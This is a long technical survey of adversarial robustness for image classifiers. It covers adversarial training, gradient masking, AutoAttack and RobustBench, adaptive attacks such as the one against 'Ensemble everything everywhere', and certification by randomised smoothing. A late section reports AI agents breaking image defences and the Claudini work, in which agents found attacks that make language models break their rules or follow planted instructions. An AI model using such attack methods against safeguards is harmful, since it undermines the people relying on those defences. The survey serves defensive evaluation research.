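To measure how many directions the samples spread over, they used the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, it is

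d = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Three equal variances give 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no resistance to attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in each class. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP's figures were similar, and its value for a string of random letters was as high as for "a photo of a bedroom".

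#### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction must pass close to every image. They work this out for an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions and a random centre, inside a cube with *D* dimensions. For a random image, the average squared distance to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where *R* is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The sixths arise because the difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has an average square of 1/6. The image cannot get any closer in the *D* − *d* directions that the ellipsoid lacks, so each of them adds 1/6. In the other *d* directions the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers *R* of that distance.

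With *D* = 3,072 and *d* = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. For an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the correct squared distance is about 50, as the paper reports. The formula gives only about 11 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which makes the distance too small when the radii differ this much. A squared distance of 50 is about a tenth of 509 but still far more than an attacker needs, since changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3. The example shows why dimension could matter, but it doesn't reproduce the distances of real attacks.

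#### The test on 18 networks

If the account is right, networks that resist attacks better should have sets that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranged from 0% to more than 70%. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the standard network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from photographs were slightly smaller, but the networks' ranking was much the same. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

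Samples from the standard network looked like noise, as did those from a network that got 43% right under attack. Some samples from a network that got 71% right were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer. These came from classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

These results are correlations, and none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Adversarial training makes a network's labels harder to change, which could by itself lengthen the path from noise to "cat" and leave the samples less like noise. The two measurements also aren't independent, because both come from the same search. If a search that starts from noise stops almost immediately, its samples are still nearly noise, which has a participation ratio close to the maximum.

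The 0.9 threshold also complicates the comparison, because standard networks often give correct labels a confidence above 0.95, while the robust ones typically give only 0.6 to 0.7. An ordinary example can therefore reach 0.9 on a standard network, but only an unusually clear one will on a robust network. Comparing the networks at thresholds matched to their usual confidence would show how much of the difference this explains.

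Strictly speaking, the set of images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9 has 3,072 dimensions for every network, including the robust ones. The probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image in the set can move slightly in all 3,072 directions and stay in it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, but is a poor guide to how much of the cube they fill. Two classes cannot both have a probability above 0.9 for the same image, so the ten sets can't each fill most of the cube. But by Shafahi and colleagues' inequality, a region with a thousandth of the volume is already close to nearly all noise images.

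### Which predictions separate the accounts

Most of these accounts can be true together. Local linearity explains how small changes add up, while Ilyas and colleagues describe which changes networks are sensitive to and why different networks share them. Those sensitivities could arise from superposition inside a layer. A network that responds to many faint patterns would also give confident labels to a wide variety of noise images, as Salvatore and colleagues found.

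In Crawford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made a network much harder to attack even though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. The strong version of the geometric account, in which the error rate alone determines how close the nearest error is, therefore does not fit real images. If it did, a network could become harder to attack only by making fewer ordinary errors.

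At ordinary perturbation budgets, adversarial examples transfer between networks and a new network can learn from them, so the idea that they are accidents of individual networks also fails. The exceptions are the weakest attacks and attacks designed not to transfer.

If the spread of the confident set causes the vulnerability, as in Salvatore and colleagues' account, then reducing that spread without using adversarial examples should make a network more robust. This prediction could not be tested on the 18 networks. If the spread is only a symptom, the participation ratio could fall while attacks remained as easy as before. If superposition is the cause, a layer with more room for the same features should be harder to attack, even if the training images still contain the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues' account predicts little improvement in that case, because the patterns would still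 help the network predict the label.

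## Training against attacks and measuring worst-case accuracy

The most durable defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it with the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues developed the version that the best defences still use. Defences are harder to test than to build because testers cannot try every possible change to an image. Many published defences looked strong only because their developers tested them with weak attacks.

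### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the training images, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attack formulas. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the developer solves the outer minimization.

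For the linear classifier that separates cats from dogs, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst change lowers the score s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss for a cat is

ln(1 + exp(−(s − ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|))).

The photograph with a score of 1.5 has an ordinary loss of 0.20. With a budget of 8/255, the worst change lowers the score by 1.93 and raises the loss to 0.93. Training on this second loss shrinks any weight that lets an attack lower the score by more than the weight raises it on ordinary images. For example, the faint cat pattern from the previous section shifts each pixel value by 2/255. A weight that uses this pattern adds 2/255 times its size to the score of an ordinary photograph, but an attack can subtract 8/255 times its size, so the best weight is zero.

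A deep network has no such formula, so the developer approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the current network to raise the loss on each image.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, using the original labels.
4. Update the weights, discard the altered images and take the next batch.

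The third step treats the altered images as fixed, although the worst-case images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient of the loss at the worst image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here because networks with ReLUs are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, however, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

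The CIFAR-10 training used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps, so each batch needed seven gradient calculations for the images and one for the weights, about eight times the computation of ordinary training. The MNIST training used 40 steps. A single fast gradient step would take much less computation, but at these budgets the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that this attack produces, and projected gradient descent still fooled it. Adversarial training also needs a larger network. Small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained adversarially.

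The table gives the accuracy of their large CIFAR-10 network. In the second and third rows, the attacker made the images to fool a different network.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Images made for an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| Images made for another adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
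| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |

### What adversarial training costs

With ordinary training, the same network labelled 95.2% of the unaltered images correctly, so adversarial training lowered accuracy on them by about eight percentage points. One reason is that an adversarially trained classifier has to ignore useful evidence that an attacker can reverse, such as the faint cat pattern.

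Adversarial training also affects confidence. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compared many CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. The networks' expected calibration error averaged 21%, against 4% for an ordinary network, and most were underconfident. Temperature scaling removed much but not all of the difference.

A network that resists one kind of change to an image may not resist another. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy simulated fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does, however, improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

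### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every change within the budget. In an ordinary image file, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, or up to about 10^3,780 versions of the image. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time in every case.

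Testers estimate worst-case accuracy by running an attack and counting the images that the network still classifies correctly. The attack may miss some altered versions that the network would misread, so the measured accuracy can be higher than the true worst-case accuracy but never lower, provided the attack makes only permitted changes.

The measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network under attack fell as the attacks improved. It was 93.2% against an attack with 40 steps from one random start, 89.3% with 100 steps from 20 starts, and 88.5% against a stronger set of attacks used later. The first estimate was about five points too high, but for other defences the error has been more than 60 points.

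### Gradient masking

Such large errors usually come from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead towards adversarial examples even though some are nearby. For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value (0 to 255) to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the linear classifier. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method leaves the image unchanged.

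The classifier is just as vulnerable with rounding as without it. If an attacker lowers a value by 8, the value crosses a rounding threshold about half the time, and the rounded value then drops by 16, so the average drop is still 8. An attacker who ignores the rounding and follows the classifier's weights still lowers the score by about 1.93, enough to change the label from "cat" to "dog".

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which came from three sources:

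- Some defences contained steps such as rounding, for which the gradient is zero, undefined or wrong. The researchers ran the image through the real defence but computed the gradient as if the awkward step were a smooth one, often one that leaves the image unchanged. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- Others altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient changed from run to run. Averaging it over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation, gave a usable direction.
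- The rest ran the image through a long series of repeated calculations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The researchers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the series.

At the budgets in the original papers, these attacks cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences. The seventh, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that was combined with some of the defences in the original papers. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

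Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many.
- An attack that sees only the outputs succeeds more often than one that uses the weights.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
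- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The third sign is the easiest to check, because an attacker with no limit can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can label all of those correctly. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticised the growing habit of treating the list as a conclusive test, especially for defences that inject random noise.

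### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent can also fail if the tester chooses a poor step size or an unsuitable loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings so the tester has nothing to tune.

The first is projected gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, with an automatic step size that starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found.

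The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss. Cross-entropy has a weakness that a defence can exploit, even by accident. If a developer multiplies the cat photograph's logits of 4, 1 and 0 by 100, the label stays the same, but the probabilities of "dog" and "frog" become so small that a computer rounds them to zero. The gradient is then also zero. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio avoids this:

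DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph, the loss is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75, and it stays −0.75 after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to produce each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

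Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and three defences from 2020. One of the three replaced the cross-entropy loss in training, another trained the network so that its gradients would resemble natural images, and the last, k-winners-take-all, kept only the largest values in each layer.

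| Defence | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| New training loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Image-like gradients | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

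A tester who used only cross-entropy would have measured a robust accuracy of 89.5% for the second network, although the true value is zero. FAB found no adversarial examples against the last network, while Square Attack did better than both gradient attacks, which is one of the five signs of masking. For the adversarially trained network, the three attacks that use gradients gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

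### RobustBench and its leaderboards

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues maintain, applies AutoAttack to published defences and ranks them. Because some designs defeat standard attacks without being robust, it accepts only networks that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. The site also shows the lowest accuracy to which any other attack has reduced each network.

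AutoAttack gives a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. The researchers added this warning because of the k-winners-take-all network. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It came from a 2024 study of how robustness grows with the scale of training. It was also first in May in the version of the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software. The table compares this network with others, including two that combine an accurate ordinary network with a robust one.

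| Dataset and L∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Top entry, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Combined networks, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Top entry, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Combined networks, 2024 | 85.21% | 38.72% |
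| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, a large vision transformer | 78.92% | 59.56% |

The ImageNet figure looks better than the CIFAR-100 one partly because the budget is half as large.

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk from about eight points to about one. Much of this improvement came from extra training data. The top entry used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The trade-off is still clear on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where the combined networks' clean accuracy is 10 points higher than the top entry's and their robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

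Progress in robust accuracy has been slower. The best CIFAR-10 network from October 2020 has a robust accuracy of 65.87%, and nearly four years of further work, up to the newest entries in 2024, added about eight points. Even the best network misreads more than a quarter of these small, ten-class images under changes that people barely notice.

### Adaptive attacks

A tester designs an adaptive attack for a particular defence after studying how it works. AutoAttack uses the same four methods on every network, so a defence can defeat it by accident or by design. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

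Several entries on its leaderboards show why this matters. Each adds a component to an adversarially trained network. MeanSparse removes small variations from the network's internal features, and another defence adds a block that behaves like a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, adaptive attack |
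|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, second network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

Every addition seemed to improve accuracy by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but under an adaptive attack every modified network scored slightly below the network it started from. For MeanSparse, the testers used BPDA to get a useful gradient through the new component. For the differential-equation block, they also made adversarial examples for the original network and tested them on the modified one. AutoAttack's warning flagged only the differential-equation block. These results leave no evidence that the additions help, though they don't prove that the additions do harm, since the original networks may not have faced equally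 thorough attacks.

### A worked case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A careful-looking test can greatly overestimate robustness, as it did for a defence from 2024. *Ensemble everything everywhere*, by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, which had been the only practical way to reach such figures.

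The network receives several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each. Separate classifiers predict the label from the network's intermediate layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines their logits so that no single layer can decide the label, even if an attacker has made its classifier extremely confident in "dog".

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
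| First | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 9 | 1 |

A simple average gives "dog" 4.0 and "cat" 2.3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores. This leaves 0, 0 and −9 for "cat", and −3, −1 and 0 for "dog". Finally, it takes one of the middle values for each class. With the second-highest value, "cat" scores 0 and "dog" and "frog" each score −1, so the label is "cat".

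The same rule hides information from an attacker. In this example, the lead of "cat" over "dog" changes with small changes to the second layer but not to the first or third, so the gradient gives no direction for attacking those two.

In the defence's favour, it had withstood AutoAttack and its gradients looked meaningful. When an attacker altered a blank image without any limit to raise its score for "cat", cat-like features appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks.

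Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and found gradient masking in two checks before designing an attack for it. First, they plotted the loss around an image and saw many sharp spikes, most of which disappeared when they held the random noise constant. Second, they retrained the network's last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

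Their own attack then removed the obstacles one at a time. The table gives the percentage accuracy remaining after each step, at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images made for a version that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5 | 19.5 |
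| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9 | 13.6 |

Replacing CrossMax with an average made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The researchers attacked this simpler network, which had useful gradients, and the resulting images also fooled the original network. Every step used an existing idea. Averaging over noise dates from Athalye and colleagues' work, and transferring attacks between networks is older. The test used only 100 images per dataset, so the results are uncertain by about six points either way, far less than the gap between 62% and 11%. The 2018 adversarially trained network, at 44%, is about four times as robust.

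The defence would not have qualified for RobustBench, because its output varies from run to run. Its meaningful gradients were also poor evidence of robustness. Robust networks tend to have them, but Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier defence, ME-Net, that had them and also turned out to be fragile.

#### When the attack is faulty

Attacks can have bugs as well. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report included results from image changes up to ten times as large as the budget allowed. Their program ran several attacks in a row and measured each one's limit from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the changes could grow with each attack. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the mistake.

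With a bug of this kind, measured robust accuracy can be too low as well as too high, because the attack no longer stays within the perturbation budget. To prevent this, the team now saves the adversarial examples to disk. A separate program loads them, checks them against the original images and runs the unmodified defence. Other researchers can use the saved images to check a result without rerunning the attack.

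### Can AI agents break defences?

Experts take a long time to design adaptive attacks, which is a strong reason to automate the work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do it. They collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 papers, using the original research code where they could get it to run. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the network's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy.

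In March 2025 the best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. Across the four stages of the task, it got 31 defences to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, carried out a working one-step attack on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Most of the failures therefore came from handling messy code and steps without a gradient, before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

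The agents did much better on 24 defences that experts had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of these but only 13% of the real ones. By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that a combination of agents broke 37%.

These results describe models from 2025, and agents have since become much better at working with large, untidy programs. The closest evidence from 2026, *Claudini*, concerns language models rather than image classifiers. Its agents received a library of existing attacks, their past results and a fixed computing budget, and repeatedly proposed and tested new methods. The attacks they discovered beat more than 30 existing ones at making language models break their rules or follow planted instructions. *Claudini* proposes requiring every new defence to survive this kind of automated search.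 For image defences, that would raise the minimum standard above AutoAttack, whose methods don't change from one network to the next.

### Certification by randomised smoothing

Even if the best known attack fails on an image, a better one might succeed. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change to the image within a certain distance alters the label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for any classifier, however large.

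The method adds random noise to the image many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise on each pixel value is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the second. The label then stays the same for every change with an L2 distance below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

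where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. Suppose that σ is 0.25 and that the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

The proof works because the noise partly hides the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image by 0.2, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by 0.2. The cloud has a standard deviation of 0.25 in that direction, so the old and new clouds overlap by about 69%. For any classifier, the share of copies labelled "cat" can therefore fall by at most 31 percentage points.

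Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "cat", the most fragile has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For a change of length ‖δ‖, its share of "cat" labels falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − ‖δ‖/σ).

For a change of 0.2 this is 68%, so "cat" still wins. It falls to 50% at a change of 0.32, the certified radius. Every other classifier with the same 90% share does at least as well, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's design or weights. The radius is also the largest that anyone could prove from these probabilities alone, since the worst-case classifier changes its label just beyond it.

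In practice, the tester can't compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit. Even if all of 1,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 when σ is 0.25. Each certificate then has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Larger samples lower this risk or extend the radius, but the tester has to run the network thousands of times for every image.

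The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one in the last column.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 2.0 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 3.0 |

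More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls. The radii are also small compared with the changes allowed in most attack tests. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attack change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount, which gives an L2 distance of 1.74, more than five times the 0.32 in the example. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, a radius of 0.5 covers changing every value by only about a third of 1/255. The guarantee is more useful against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

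A certificate proves that the smoothed classifier's label is stable, but not that the label is correct, and it does not apply to the network inside that classifier. No later discovery can overturn a certificate, whereas a stronger attack may succeed where an earlier one failed. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, so the true value lies between them.

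RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with known lower and upper limits on its worst-case accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its developers used a different method of proof to certify an accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 32.64%, so the true worst-case accuracy lies within a range of 0.4 points. Making the network certifiable greatly reduced its ordinary accuracy, and it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The top entry has only a known upper limit, 73.71%. Eight years of attacks on the 2018 adversarially trained network have lowered its reported accuracy by only three points, which suggests that the top entry's figure is also roughly right, but nobody has proved it.

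## When an altered image no longer shows what its label says

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if the original label still fits the altered image. Researchers who test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 assume that no change of that size can turn a horse into a different animal. This assumption causes few problems with ordinary networks, which can be fooled by changes too faint for people to notice. An attack on a robust network has to change features that people can see, and sometimes it changes them so much that people no longer see a horse.

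### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far adversarial training could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the test loss under attack:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

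N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss remaining with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The researchers let B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones, so the formula could also predict the result of training on perfect imitations.

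The formula was useful within the measured range. It indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, was about one percentage point more accurate under attack. Further scaling produced the network that now leads the RobustBench list.

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The leading network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction covers up to a billion times more computation than has been tested. It also assumes that nobody finds a better training method or network design.

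### People reading the attacked images

To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three members of the team labelled each altered image and rated their confidence as high or low. The three team members then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, the people gave about 64% of the altered images their original label, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

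The researchers called an altered image valid if two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, chose the original label. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the raters chose the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the image into one of another animal or vehicle. The rest showed no clear object.

| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
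|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Network's correct answers plus the average person's on the rest | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images therefore account for about 7 of the network's 26 points of error. The other 19 points come from misreading images that still match their labels.

The agreement between the two figures near 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it had misread about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, which implies that they also misread more than one in ten of the unaltered ones. Some of their errors therefore come from CIFAR-10's low resolution, not from the attack. AutoAttack also targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% does not measure human worst-case accuracy, as the researchers acknowledge. Because the attack alters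 the images differently for each network, a tester who wants to remove invalid ones has to repeat the human check for every network.

Later evidence is consistent with this but limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks within 8/255 on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well, but this is based on looking through examples, not on a measured rate. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers spotted changes of 8/255, the usual limit, more than 80% of the time, though a person can notice noise on a picture of a horse and still see a horse.

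### When the meaning changes and the answer does not

A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the content of the image has changed. For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 computes ten logits, each a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in the image. The image can therefore change in at least 3,062 independent directions without affecting any logit, and some combinations of those changes may turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a ship.

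*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an ImageNet network that can run backwards. The network converts an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, then uses 1,000 of them as logits and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. The network was about as accurate as a standard ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5%. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152.

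Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence available. To address this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make that prediction impossible.

Those changes could be of any size, so Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether changes within the size limits used in robustness tests could also alter what an image shows. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and made the original as similar to it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by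 hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of digits. With a budget of 0.4, it succeeded on 37%, and alterations made by hand succeeded on 88%. Both budgets are far larger than 8/255, but earlier robustness tests on MNIST had used them.

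Robust networks did worse than ordinary ones on these digits. When changes within a perturbation limit of 0.3 made people see a new digit, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the same label as people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at that limit never did. The second network had learned to keep its answer after any change within the limit, including changes that turned a 3 into a 5.

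The same thing happened to a network whose developers had proved that it would keep the correct test label on at least 87% of images under any change up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed answers that people considered wrong. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

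#### The trade-off between the two failures

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance measure. They replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 distance of 19. Random noise with the same L2 distance is hardly visible. A network that keeps its answer under every change of that size must call the pineapple a goldfinch, but a network guaranteed to keep its answer only under smaller changes may misread the noisy goldfinch.

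A better distance measure would solve this, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels, a program could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

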